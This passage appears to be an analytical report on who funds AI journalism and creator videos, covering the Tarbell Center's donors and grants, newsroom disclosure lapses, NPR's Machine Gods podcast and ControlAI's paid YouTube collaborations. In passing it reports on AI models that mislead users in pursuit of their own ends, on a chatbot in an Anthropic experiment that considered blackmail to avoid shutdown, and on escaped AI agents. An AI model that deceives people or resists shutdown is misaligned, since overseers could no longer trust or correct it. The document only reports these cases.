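| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 0.6% | $150,000 | 1.8% |
| Seven small donors | $39,193 | 0.2% | $10,543 | 0.1% |
| All donors | $25,993,457 | 100% | $8,347,807 | 100% |

The earlier column leaves out Coefficient Giving's February 2026 grant, Tallinn's September 2026 grant and six small donations, totaling $28,650, made through Manifund's fundraising platform. Tarbell returned those six donations in September 2026 because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who used to run the trading firm tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX. The database still counts the donations as received.

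The true total is probably higher. According to Amuse on X, Tarbell lists Longview Philanthropy among its donors of $1 million or more, but the database includes no grant from Longview. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists several other donors that are missing from the database, including the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation.

Press reports have put Open Philanthropy's giving at only $4.7 million, less than a quarter of the $23.1 million in the database. The lower figure matches three of its grants:

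$999,000 + $816,000 + $2,888,000 = $4,703,000.

The database lists five grants from this donor. Amuse on X gives a total of $5,291,930 for the database's 2024 and 2025 entries, and subtracting the second and third grants above leaves a fourth grant of $1,587,930. The fifth is the $16,810,000 grant of February 2026. Adding the fourth and fifth grants to the $4,703,000 gives $23,100,930, which accounts for the difference between the two totals.

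Open Philanthropy originally announced the first grant for the fellowship as $575,000 to Training for Good. A later version of the grant description, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*, gives $999,000 and notes that the amount changed in February 2025. In both versions, Open Philanthropy placed the fellowship under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". This is good evidence that it chose the programme as part of an effort to enlarge the movement, but it does not show what the fellows went on to write.

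### How much the Future of Life Institute paid

OpenAI complained about one of Tarbell's smaller institutional donors. The institute gave its $150,000 in 2024, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide. As a share of everything recorded before 2026, that is

$150,000 ÷ $8,347,807 = 1.8%.

Open Philanthropy may have made its $1,587,930 grant after OpenAI complained. Excluding that grant, the institute's share was 2.2%. If Tarbell pooled its money, the institute in effect paid about $900 to $1,550 of the NBC fellow's yearly stipend, depending on which share applies and whether the stipend was $50,000 or $70,000. Nothing suggests that Tarbell saved the whole gift for the 2025 class, but if it did, the gift would cover about 19% of 16 stipends at $50,000 each.

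OpenAI may not have known how small the gift was. The Washington Examiner reviewed Tarbell's disclosures at about the same time and could report only that the institute had given between $100,000 and $1 million. A gift of $1 million would have been about 11% of the center's recorded funding. Publishing exact amounts would have had no downside for Tarbell and would have made the complaint look much weaker.

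Tallinn, one of the institute's co-founders, had also supplied 15.6% of Tarbell's money, so together he and the institute had supplied about 17%. He gave through a separate fund and has his own reasons for giving, so it would be wrong to treat the two as one donor. But a reader deciding how much to discount a story might want to know about both.

OpenAI had a better argument that it apparently did not make to NBC, which is that a story damaging OpenAI could financially benefit the people paying the reporter. Moskovitz and Tallinn, who were together behind about 90% of Tarbell's recorded money at the time, had both invested in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Tallinn led one of Anthropic's early funding rounds in 2021, according to Amuse on X. Tarbell refuses donations from the leading AI companies but accepts them from people who own shares in them.

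Some facts weaken the case that the donors used the fellowship to help their investment in Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake worth an estimated $500 million into a nonprofit in 2025, and Moskovitz had already promised to give away any profits. Open Philanthropy also had ties to both companies, having made a grant to OpenAI in 2017. Tani found that some fellows' stories criticized Anthropic as well as OpenAI, although he did not count them.

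The dispute does not appear to have discouraged the main donor. Coefficient Giving's February 2026 grant came about two months after the Semafor article and was twice as large as all of Tarbell's earlier recorded funding combined. In September 2025 Tarbell was trying to raise $6.4 million for its 2026 expansion. The grant was more than two and a half times that amount, though it may be meant to last several years. Tani reported that the center's later $10 million pledge includes grants to newsrooms themselves.

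### The Examiner's review of fellows' articles

The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 class and found that AI safety and regulation were "among the topics that appeared most frequently". It did not say how many articles it had read, how it had sorted them or how many fell under each topic, so readers cannot check the finding or tell what share of the articles covered AI safety and regulation.

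The newspaper did list eight kinds of danger that fellows had covered:

- chatbots enabling self-harm or eating disorders
- leaks of sensitive data
- deepfakes and misinformation
- AI models that pursue their own ends while misleading users
- cheating with AI
- bigotry in AI models
- damage to the historical record
- energy use by data centres

Only one of these, models that mislead users in pursuit of their own ends, has much to do with the fear of losing control of AI. The other seven are mostly present harms, although the worry about the historical record is partly about the future, and none of the eight is about extinction. Most of the list would fit on the website of DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute. The only item the Washington Examiner mentioned about human extinction was a favourable book review in The Argument, a centre-left outlet. Open Philanthropy had given The Argument $1 million,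 but the money was for journalism about economic growth and progress and did not go through Tarbell.

This makes the review poor evidence that donors paid fellows to spread talk of extinction. It fits better with the milder suspicion that donors benefit from any story that makes people want AI regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues recommended that approach to the AI-safety movement in 2025. But the same stories would appear if fellows were just covering AI news, and we can't tell from the review which explanation is right because it includes no other reporters.

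A fair test would compare each fellow's articles with those of other AI reporters at the same outlet over the same months. If 30% of the fellows' articles were about safety or regulation, compared with 28% of their colleagues', the difference would be very small. If the colleagues' share were 10%, the critics would have found something important, though they would still need to check whether editors had hired the fellows to cover that subject. Whoever sorts the articles by topic should do so without seeing the bylines.

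The Washington Examiner was also unclear about what would count as balance. It acknowledged that a handful of the fellows' stories described useful applications of AI, but objected that the same fellows "often pen negative pieces as well". Its example was the fellow at the South China Morning Post, who reported in October that AI had made research at a Chinese technology company more efficient, and a few days later covered a study that found AI's excessive flattery could harm mental health. Most editors would hope for a reporter to write both favourable and unfavourable stories. The Examiner also noted that negative headlines attract more readers, which is true regardless of who pays the reporter.

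Its point about NBC's budget was stronger. NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow started work. This doesn't prove that the fellow replaced anyone, but the network could add an AI reporter at no cost, while it would have had to pay to keep a laid-off reporter who covered another subject.

It is also unclear how much AI coverage the fellowships added overall. Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares the donors' fears, reviewed Tarbell in a November 2025 post that Manifund quotes. He said there was already plenty of technology reporting, and he was not sure that people who wanted to do this work needed fellowships. He still thought Tarbell deserved more money, because it seemed unusual and a small sum per person could help someone get started.

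### How Tarbell, its donors and the newsrooms replied

Crosson told Tani that Tarbell keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and the fellows' work and "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". He also said it was telling that OpenAI had tried to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. These are reasonable answers to a charge of editorial control, and nothing public contradicts them, but they do not address Alexander Muse's objection, which is about selection. Crosson came closer to addressing it when he told the Washington Examiner that Tarbell supports journalism "from a wide range of perspectives". The 2025 host list partly supports this, since it included The Dispatch, a conservative outlet, but it does not show whether the fellows themselves hold a range of views.

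Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's director of communications, said the grantmaker has "no involvement in coverage decisions". She described its view that AI has enormous potential but could bring unprecedented risks as common sense shared across the political spectrum. Bajekal was previously executive editor of Time, which has hosted four Tarbell fellows. Her career is a sign that the donor and some of the newsrooms are closely connected, but it is not evidence that anyone arranged coverage.

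The newsrooms said little publicly. One media executive whose outlet had worked with Tarbell, and who would not be named, told Tani that this was "just OpenAI looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". Marius Hobbhahn, an AI-safety researcher whom fellows had interviewed, wrote on Tarbell Center's fundraising page that they had usually read the papers they asked him about and made fewer factual errors than the average journalist. He stressed that he did not mean they shared his opinions. But he wrote this while directing $10,000 to Tarbell, which made him both a source for the fellows and a funder of their employer. Tarbell has since returned the money, for reasons unrelated to that conflict.

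Tani credited the fellows with interesting stories and real scoops, some of them positive about AI. He still thought editors should hesitate, because trust in the media was at a record low and AI was one of the biggest stories in the world. His argument does not depend on any fellow having slanted a story, because a newsroom can publish an accurate report, as NBC apparently did, and still give the company involved an easy way to change the subject.

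A newsroom could accept the reporter and reduce that risk by naming the funders from the start. When CNN hired a reporter to cover nuclear threats in June 2026, its press release said that the Outrider Foundation, which wants to dismantle nuclear weapons, was supporting his work and that CNN kept full editorial control. The Washington Free Beacon still attacked the arrangement in *Anti-Nuke Charity Pays for CNN Reporter on Nuke Beat*, but CNN had already disclosed who the sponsor was.

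According to Gazetteer SF's *San Francisco Standard is going ‘AI-native’*, OpenAI is itself a partner, with Microsoft, in a newsroom fellowship programme run by the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news. That programme helps newsrooms build and use AI tools, so it raises a different concern from paying someone to report on AI companies. The San Francisco Standard and the Seattle Times have taken part in it and are also Tarbell partner newsrooms.

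It can be hard to find a neutral judge because so many newsrooms and nonprofits have ties to funders. When Tani asked a leading thinker on media ethics in nonprofits about the Tarbell fellowships, the person declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

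## Reporting grants and missing disclosures in 2026

The Tarbell Center also pays freelancers and staff reporters for individual stories about AI. In June 2026 The Dossier made these grants its main evidence for what it called an "AI Fear Factory". Jordan Schachtel wrote there that Tarbell pays journalists an average of more than $7,600 per article, and up to $20,000 for one. Over the next five months, critics complained about who had won the grants, newsrooms that hid who paid their reporters, a large gift to NPR, and a new opinion writer at the New York Times.

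### The price of an article

Schachtel attributes the $7,600 average to Tarbell's "own public accounting" but gives neither the number of articles nor the total spent. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*, reports that grants run from $1,000 to $20,000. The average is plausible because it falls within that range, somewhat below the middle.

The total is less striking. Tarbell had committed about $400,000 over four years, mostly through programmes for early-career journalists and individual reporting projects, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*. An AI system drafted that article, largely from Semafor's reporting, and Abu-Fadel edited it, so the figure is second-hand. It can hardly include the fellows' pay, because the 16 fellows of 2025 could have cost up to $800,000 on their own. If the whole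 $400,000 went on articles at Schachtel's average price, it paid for

$400,000 ÷ $7,600 ≈ 53 articles,

or about one a month. The *Courier*, Joan Ferris's imaginary newspaper, prints 500 articles about AI in a year. A long investigation in a national newspaper can matter more than dozens of routine stories, but 53 articles in four years can't explain the tone of AI coverage in general. The $400,000 is also only about 1.5% of the money Tarbell had received by September 2026.

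Alexander Muse repeated Schachtel's figure in Amuse on X and said it is more than most reporters earn in a month. It is more than Joan earns, which is $5,000 a month. But Roush notes that a grant can cover any reporting cost, including the journalist's time. A freelancer who spent two months on a $7,600 investigation and paid for travel from that money would earn much less a month than Joan.

Muse also claims that the subject of the funded stories is "almost always the same", namely that AI is a catastrophe in slow motion. Neither he nor Schachtel sorts the stories by subject, so their readers can't tell how many are about extinction. Tarbell's calls for applications give some idea of what it wants. The June call that Roush reported had the same six focus areas as a call with a March 2026 deadline, which fundsforNGOs reproduced.

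| Focus area | Closest subject |
|---|---|
| Accountability reporting on frontier AI companies | Company accountability |
| AI policy and politics | Other |
| AI explainers and analysis | Any, including extinction risk |
| AI in government and militaries | Mostly present harms |
| AI labour impacts | Mostly present harms |
| AI developments in China | Other |

Extinction does not have its own area, but stories about it could fall under several of them, since Schachtel says that Tarbell's website steers applicants towards companies' safety pledges and "dangerous capabilities". A story about a laboratory that broke a promise to test its models for such capabilities would be about company accountability, even though the promise was about catastrophe. Anyone sorting the stories would first need a rule for such cases.

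Data centres are also missing from the list, although Muse's subtitle mentions "Anti-Data Center Journalists". Tarbell has funded at least one report on data centres, in August 2026. But Muse's evidence of organised opposition to them involves other donors, and he concedes that this part of his case relies more on "motive plus mechanism" than on admissions.

### Muse's application for a grant

Muse applied for a Tarbell grant to test his argument about "selection power". Applicants had to describe what they had published on the subject and what they planned to write, which he called "selection power reduced to a form". But an editor considering a pitch from an unknown freelancer wants the same information to judge whether the person can do the work, so the form shows that Tarbell could select by viewpoint but not that it does.

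In November 2026, Muse reported in Amuse on X that Tarbell had rejected his grant application. He had asked other journalists to apply, and he wrote that Tarbell had also rejected every one he knew who was favourable to, or even neutral about, AI or data centres. He did not say how many there were, what they had proposed or what reasons Tarbell gave. He concluded that Tarbell had given the grants to people whose applications already matched its views.

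A refusal is weak evidence for that conclusion, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a fair Tarbell would fund 10% of all applicants, whatever their views, and that a biased Tarbell would fund only 2% of those who share Muse's. The fair one would reject him 90% of the time and the biased one 98% of the time. Someone who started out thinking that bias and fairness were equally likely should, after his rejection, put the chance of bias at

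98 ÷ (98 + 90) = 52%.

An acceptance would have been much more informative. It would have cut the chance of bias to

2 ÷ (2 + 10) = 17%.

The same imbalance appears whenever a programme rejects most of its applicants. Muse had picked a test, and he would learn almost nothing from its most likely result.

Several rejections are stronger evidence of bias than one. If Tarbell had rejected Muse and five like-minded colleagues, the same assumptions would raise the chance of bias to about 63%. But that figure holds only if Muse counted everyone he asked and their proposals were as good as the winners'. He also doesn't say whether he knows any critics of AI who applied, and if Tarbell rejected all of them too, there is no pattern to explain.

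Tarbell may have rejected Muse because its grants are for original reporting, and he describes his work as daily political analysis. He had also publicly accused Tarbell of paying for propaganda while it was considering his application. If the judges held that against him, they were unfair to a critic of Tarbell, but that wouldn't show they were unfair to people who think AI is safe.

A better experiment would pair reporters with similar experience, one known for alarm about AI and the other for scepticism, and have both propose the same investigation. If the alarmed reporters won grants clearly more often over 20 or 30 pairs, that would prove Muse's claim.

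### What the selection criteria favour

Tarbell says on its profile on Idealist, a website for nonprofit jobs, that some programmes have priority areas but that within them it chooses "based on merit and understanding, not ideological alignment". The published criteria are mostly consistent with this, but they lean towards critical stories. According to fundsforNGOs, the grants are for stories that "uncover underexplored risks, inform policy discussions, or explain AI developments". Underexplored benefits are not listed, so a reporter who wanted to show that an AI system saves lives in a hospital would have to present the story as an explainer.

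A funder can prefer reporting on AI risks without favoring stories about extinction. An investigation into whether a company exaggerates the dangers of its models to impress investors would count as accountability reporting, and the AI-ethics scholars would welcome it.

Muse quotes more revealing criteria in his November essay. Tarbell looks for gaps in coverage and outlets that could fill them, prefers stories that reach "people with decision-making power", and counts "catalyzing policy change" as a measure of success. Muse calls this "a lobbying operation with bylines". That goes too far, because the quoted criteria name no policy, and an article that persuaded Congress to drop a bad AI law would also have changed policy. But Tarbell's call for its 2025 fellowship mentioned journalists driving engagement with particular policy proposals and safety standards. Together, the two documents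 suggest that Tarbell wants its stories to affect legislation and has some idea of the direction it wants.

According to Schachtel, an independent panel scores the applications, and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. He is right that this gives the staff real power, particularly because judges are most likely to disagree about unusual or provocative proposals. The panel's independence would not be much of a safeguard if staff decided 20 of every 50 grants, though it would hardly matter if they decided only two.

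Scott, Bunce and Wright's interviews about foundation-funded international news support a modest version of Muse's argument, that funders select by topic. It is harder to infer from their work that funders select by viewpoint, because humanitarian reporting has no obvious counterpart to the accelerationists, who think AI risk is mostly a false alarm.

Muse's best analogy is a university chair. He writes that a donor who endows a chair in AI safety never reads the professor's manuscripts, but gives the university a permanent reason to employ someone who thinks AI is dangerous. The analogy fits the fellowships better than the reporting grants, because a grant ends when the story is finished, whereas a fellow spends months on the AI beat and may stay on afterwards.

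### Who told readers about the fellows

Every story that Tarbell supports with a reporting grant is supposed to carry a line disclosing the grant. Schachtel quotes that line at the start of his article but later claims that readers have "no way of knowing" that a donor's foundation paid for the story. He is partly right, because the line names Tarbell but not Coefficient Giving.

The disclosure rule for fellows is looser. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, told Fox News that host newsrooms must disclose the fellowship on the reporter's author page, according to Muse. Abu-Fadel writes only that Tarbell asks its partners to disclose the support, and neither account mentions a penalty for newsrooms that don't. This is backwards, because a freelancer who received $5,000 for one story has to tell everyone who reads it, while a newsroom can mention a fellow's $70,000 salary on a page that few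 readers open.

On 4 August 2026, Fox News published its own review, Briceno's *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters* (2026). It reported that major outlets, including TIME and The Verge, were not telling readers that a nonprofit backed by an Anthropic investor was paying their AI reporters. Some of these outlets were covering OpenAI and Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. By November, two writers hostile to Tarbell had found fellows whose funding was disclosed: Muse, in his essay on Jensen Huang's resignation, and an unnamed writer, in Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026).

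| Outlet | Date | What readers could learn | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | August 2026 | No disclosure | Briceno |
| The Verge | August 2026 | No disclosure | Briceno |
| TIME | September 2026 | No disclosure with a cover story | Townhall, citing Schachtel |
| The Verge | November 2026 | Page identified the writer as a senior Tarbell fellow | Amuse on X |
| USA Today | November 2026 | Disclosure in the article | Amuse on X |
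| The Dispatch | November 2026 | Line in the writer's biography | Freedom Bunker |

The Verge may have changed its practice after Fox's report, but the two entries could also reflect different standards. Briceno wanted readers to know that Tarbell has a backer who invested in Anthropic. A page that calls someone a Tarbell fellow satisfies Tarbell's rule but doesn't tell readers about that backer, and most readers have never heard of Tarbell, let alone its donors. USA Today did best of the outlets in the table because its readers did not have to look elsewhere.

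TIME's omission is the most serious. Its cover story, "The AI Tipping Point", described a hypothetical AI that improves itself until it can overpower humanity. Townhall describes two of the story's three authors, Harry Booth and Billy Perrigo, as affiliated with Tarbell, and readers who knew about the connection could have taken it into account. Unlike most of the fellows' articles that the Washington Examiner listed in 2025, the story was directly about losing control of AI, and it appeared about six weeks after Fox had named TIME.

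One weakness in the criticism is that Schachtel says Tarbell funds both writers, but "affiliated" could also describe people whose fellowships had ended. Townhall doesn't say which is true, or whether the writers' author pages mentioned Tarbell. A current salary would clearly require disclosure with the article. A past fellowship is a closer call, but mentioning it would have been wise in a cover story about the same danger that worries the donors.

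The cover is also not good evidence that Tarbell placed the story. It came out days after Jacob Coxon's warning made headlines, during a summer of incidents with escaped AI agents, when any news magazine might have put the subject on its cover.

Muse wants newsrooms to disclose not only who funds a Tarbell fellow's salary, but also when an expert the fellow quotes works for an organization with the same donors as Tarbell. He praises the USA Today reporter for disclosing her fellowship but complains that her readers could not have known that her source's employer shared Tarbell's two largest donors. His proposal would burden reporters, who would have to look up the funding of everyone they quote. The requirement is reasonable for an expert who is central to a story, particularly now that public databases list most of the large AI-safety grants.

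### The $10 million fund and NPR

In October 2026 the sums became much larger. Tani reported that Tarbell would begin making grants to newsrooms as institutions, with $10 million to spend by the end of 2027. The first grant, of $480,000, went to *Machine Gods*, a new NPR video podcast with Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, the former hosts of *Hard Fork*. Tani also reported a separate $250,000 for NPR's "Power and Influence" desk to expand its coverage of how AI intersects with politics, money and power.

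The podcast's grant alone was larger than the roughly $400,000 that Tarbell had committed over the previous four years. The two grants total $730,000, or 7.3% of the fund. Abu-Fadel reports that most future grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, though selected projects could receive multimillion-dollar grants. If no grant exceeds $500,000, the remaining $9.27 million would pay for between 19 and 185 grants. At Joan's salary, $250,000 would employ a reporter for about four years, so even a medium-sized grant could determine whether a newsroom has an AI team.

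Tarbell hopes to support investigative teams and AI sections at national outlets. Abu-Fadel describes its priorities as reporting on frontier AI companies and on how those companies and "aligned political groups" influence American politics and regulation. The list does not mention AI-safety donors, who also try to influence regulation, for example by paying for the Horizon fellows in Congress.

Crosson describes two firewalls, one that keeps donors out of Tarbell's work and another that keeps Tarbell out of the work of the newsrooms it funds. The second matters more to readers, because Tarbell has its own views about AI's dangers and would not need a donor's prompting to suggest a story. Neither firewall covers Tarbell's choice of newsrooms, and Muse thinks the influence lies in that choice. Crosson told Semafor that the new fund would let Tarbell support a wider range of perspectives, but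 the first two grants, both for projects at the same broadcaster, are too few to show whether it will.

NPR's desk will be a good test of the second firewall. It covers money and power in AI, so it should eventually examine Moskovitz and Tallinn, whose money reaches it through Tarbell. If it investigates them as thoroughly as it investigates OpenAI, the critics will have to give the firewall some credit.

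*Machine Gods* launched on 21 October with an episode about rogue AI agents. Roose had promised "AI realism", a show that would treat AI as neither utopia nor catastrophe. According to Freedom Bunker, four of the first 11 episodes had segments on catastrophic danger from AI, a count made by Kevin Bass, a researcher who has been tracing what he calls the "Anthropic Network". Rogue agents had been in the news all summer, which could explain some of those segments. Episodes of *Hard Fork*, which Roose and Newton hosted before the grant, would make a useful comparison. If they talked about catastrophe just as often there, then Tarbell chose to fund hosts who already had the emphasis it liked, and the grant didn't change what they said.

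The show does tell its audience about its funding. At least two episodes ended by thanking Tarbell, the Hewlett Foundation and Emerson Collective for "generous support". Both also opened with advertisements for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that promotes careers in AI safety and whose largest funder is Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's money therefore probably reached the show in two ways, only one of which the closing credits covered. Muse adds that people who saw the hosts' opinions on X without playing an episode learned nothing about who paid. Freedom Bunker, though hostile, concedes that no grant record connects money to a particular episode or article.

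According to Muse, Newton also sits on the panel that judges Tarbell's individual reporting grants, so he now helps choose which reporters receive money from an organisation that gave his own show nearly half a million dollars. This makes his position more awkward than the credits suggest, though there is no sign that he had any say over the podcast's grant, which came from a different fund. Roose told Semafor that Newton had worked with Tarbell before, through his newsletter Platformer, and that Tarbell did not interfere in editorial decisions. Roose has an obvious interest in saying so, although he and Newton are also well placed to know.

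### Jasmine Sun and the New York Times

On 17 November 2026, the New York Times announced that it had hired Jasmine Sun as an Opinion writer to write a weekly newsletter on AI and contribute to editorials about technology. The next day, the paper published her essay on what she had learned from a year of talking to Anthropic's employees. The essay discussed their views on AI safety and whether the company could keep to its mission once it had public shareholders. That same day, Anthropic set the price of its shares for its stock-market debut at $83 each.

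The Times did not tell readers that one of Anthropic's investors had recently paid Sun, according to 凤凰网's *纽约时报AI专栏作者被曝接受Anthropic投资方资助，刊文未披露资金关系引独立性争议* (2026). The article, on a Chinese news site, relays a report by the American website ZeroHedge. The investor, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network, gave Sun $50,000 through its reporters-in-residence programme in the first half of 2026. She had also received a grant from Tarbell.

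Omidyar Network bought $1.5 million of Anthropic shares in March 2024, when the bankrupt exchange FTX was selling its assets. The stake was worth more than $55 million when trading opened. At that value, a 1% change in the share price would raise or lower the stake's value by about $550,000, which is 11 times what Omidyar Network had paid Sun. Omidyar Network says on its website that it organised a group of philanthropic investors in Anthropic and has helped the company keep its social commitments. An essay about whether Anthropic would keep those commitments was therefore partly about work Omidyar Network says it has done.

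Both funders replied. Crosson said Tarbell had not paid for the Times essay. Its grant was for an August report on data centres, which disclosed the funding. Omidyar Network said its resident reporters have full editorial autonomy. In 凤凰网's account of the replies, neither funder disputed that Sun received the money, which partly confirms the story. ZeroHedge remains the source for the $50,000 figure. Its report did not include a response from the Times, and 凤凰网 notes that there is no direct evidence of any investor interfering with what Sun wrote.

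Crosson's answer is good as far as Tarbell is concerned. A reporter who discloses a grant in the story it funded does not need to disclose it again in everything they write afterwards, though Tarbell's main donor had also invested in Anthropic and a careful editor might have mentioned it. Omidyar Network's answer about autonomy doesn't address the complaint, which was about what readers were told. If Sun spent a year on the essay, as its title says, she was probably talking to Anthropic's employees while an Anthropic shareholder was paying her. The Times should have told readers that. The omission was Sun's mistake unless she had told her editors about the residency, in which case it was theirs.

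The story became less accurate as it spread. On 30 November the conservative site HotAir published Strom's *NYTimes* (2026), whose full headline accused the newspaper of ignoring "That Anthropic Funding Behind Our New AI Opinion Writer". None of the known payments came from Anthropic. Omidyar Network bought its Anthropic shares from FTX in 2024, so Anthropic received no money from that purchase. The headline could accurately have said "funding from an Anthropic shareholder", which would still have embarrassed the Times.

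Sun's case also fits poorly with the accusation that donors pay for stories about extinction. Omidyar Network is not one of the main AI-safety donors, and it stood to gain financially from Anthropic's success. Someone trying to frighten the public about AI would not obviously benefit from an essay about the beliefs of Anthropic's staff on the day the company priced its shares. The problem is a conflict of interest of a kind that business editors have dealt with for decades.

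Critics have applied the same standard to much older and smaller payments. Townhall pointed out that Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could end humanity, had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. A profile of Coxon might well include the scholarship, because it helps explain how he entered the field. It is much less relevant than Sun's residency to a short news story about Coxon's resignation, because four years had passed and he had since worked for Anthropic, which every article about him already mentioned.

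## Paid online videos and the AI industry's own media spending

Some sponsors of online videos openly describe their part in making them, whereas critics of the Tarbell Center have not identified an article that a donor wrote or edited. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, wants an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than all of humanity together. It pays YouTube creators to warn their viewers about extinction.

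ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views across all its videos in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of SciShow, a science channel run by the author and YouTuber Hank Green, drew 1.8 million. Many of those people would have watched SciShow that week whatever the subject, so ControlAI probably paid mainly to reach SciShow's existing audience.

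### What ControlAI's money buys

In a fundraising post, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write that ControlAI's communications "solely focus on extinction risk". ControlAI counts it as a failure if its staff spend time promoting concern about job losses, AI ethics or autonomous weapons. The post lists 14 collaborations with creators but doesn't separate the paid ones from the free ones.

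ControlAI's best-documented collaboration is with Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that makes animated explainers. *RA x ControlAI video what if AI just keeps getting smarter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Arthur Frost, one of the channel's writers, wrote the script with Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive. They adapted it from *The Compendium*, an online text, with "extensive feedback and rounds of iteration from ControlAI". The video describes human extinction from superintelligence as the "default path" if companies keep building AI as they do now.

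The sponsor helped write what the audience heard in that video. This is much closer to editorial control than anything known about the Tarbell fellowships. The contract isn't public, so it is unclear whether ControlAI could also have blocked the video.

The narrator thanks ControlAI "for making this explainer possible" and asks viewers to visit its website and join the movement. The disclosure is clear, but it comes at the end, so viewers who stop early miss it. The narrator also says the subject "has always been important to us", and other videos on the channel support this, so ControlAI seems to have chosen a partner that already agreed with it.

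Green told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes other views seriously and wants his audience to hear a variety of them. Viewers who trust SciShow because of Green might want to know that he doubts the sponsor's main claim. A critic complains on their personal site, fromjason.xyz, that Green's AI videos rely on Anthropic, the Center for AI Safety and ControlAI as sources. If a sponsor is also a source, the sponsorship disclosure should mention both roles.

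ControlAI's fees are not public either, but its own figures for advertising allow a rough comparison. It puts the average price of YouTube advertising at about $9 per thousand views, so showing adverts 1.6 million times would cost

1,600,000 ÷ 1,000 × $9 = $14,400.

A creator could charge much more than that, because viewers listen to a host they like but skip adverts. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, a plan for a three-month paid programme, estimates that a dollar spent on AI-safety video buys about 120 minutes of viewing. If the average viewer of the paid collaboration watched for five minutes, 1.6 million views at that rate would cost about $67,000. Neither figure is a good guess at the actual fee, but both suggest that a group with a modest budget can afford to reach a very large audience.

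Smaller creators cost far less. A funding request on Manifund proposed paying $100 for a short video with 5,000 to 50,000 views and $400 for one with more than 100,000. It described the lowest rate as roughly $2 to $4 per thousand views, although $100 for 5,000 views is $20 per thousand.

Critics could easily misreport ControlAI's proposed spending as money already spent. Miotti and colleagues propose $16 million a year for adverts, but only if donors raise the group's annual budget to about $50 million. They want people to see each key message at least seven to ten times and hope to increase American impressions from about 200 million to around two billion. The two popular videos together had 3.4 million views, so most of ControlAI's reach must come from elsewhere, though an impression may be only a glimpse of an advert.

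ControlAI also wants viewers to write to their lawmakers. More than 30,000 people have used its website to send over 200,000 messages about superintelligence. That is a better measure of influence than views, although the figures come from ControlAI and some of the senders may have been worried before they saw anything it paid for.

### Training creators

Other groups pay people to become regular AI communicators. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, supported about a dozen experienced creators, including former climate activists and someone who used to make videos about romance novels. It required them to devote 60% of their content during the programme to AI's effects on society. This could include automation at work as well as catastrophe, so a fellow could have met the requirement without mentioning extinction. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about AI and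 jobs.

According to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, the fellows made more than 260 pieces of content with an estimated seven million views, or about 27,000 each. Afterwards, 60% of the fellows received funding, contracts or partnerships from groups including ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. A fellow who hoped for such a contract had a reason to make videos those groups would like.

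The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which organised the 2023 extinction statement, has similar plans. When it announced that it had hired John Sherman to lead its public campaigns, CAIS listed emotional video adverts, "strategic influencer collaborations" and "targeted print and media placements". A placement can be an advert that a group buys or an article that it persuades an editor to run, and critics of the AI-safety movement could reasonably ask which one CAIS meant.

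Creators also have their own reasons to frighten people. Drew Spartz, who runs the AI-safety channel Species, told the Berkeley audience about a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper. It went on to get 10 million views, almost three times as many as ControlAI's two popular videos combined.

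### The Future of Life Institute's creators and advertisements

The Future of Life Institute's Digital Media Accelerator began in 2025 and has funded 30 projects. The institute plans to spend $100,000 a month on the program. Its $150,000 gift to Tarbell, which OpenAI brought up with NBC, equals a month and a half of that budget.

The Future of Life Institute publishes the terms of its *Digital Media Accelerator*. Creators must disclose the funding "in a manner appropriate for their platform", which gives them considerable discretion. The programme prefers people who will make AI safety a regular part of their output. Since September 2026 it has given priority to three topics: the industry's race to replace people and how to change course, the harms and incidents that advanced AI causes, and the possibility of losing control of it. The programme openly selects by viewpoint, since an applicant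 who thinks the danger is exaggerated would have trouble fitting a proposal under any of these topics.

Its advertising budget is larger than that of the creator programme, which would spend $1.2 million a year. In February 2026 the institute announced a campaign called Protect What's Human, which could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what’s human* (2026) reported that North Carolina's share alone was $1.2 million, for television, streaming and online adverts.

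The adverts are about work and family. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, quotes one that praises the hands that built America and says a machine can't "teach a son right from wrong". The announcement, which never uses the word "extinction", also quotes Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide.

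ControlAI would consider this the wrong message. Miotti and colleagues think a vague public dislike of AI is insufficient, and "sometimes actively harmful", because governments will then settle for weak measures. The Future of Life Institute is trying to win over people already worried about jobs, children and chatbots. Each group agrees on a message with the creators or advertisers it pays, but these two well-known sponsors disagree about what the public should hear, which is evidence against a single script for the whole movement.

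### Paid creators and newsroom reporters

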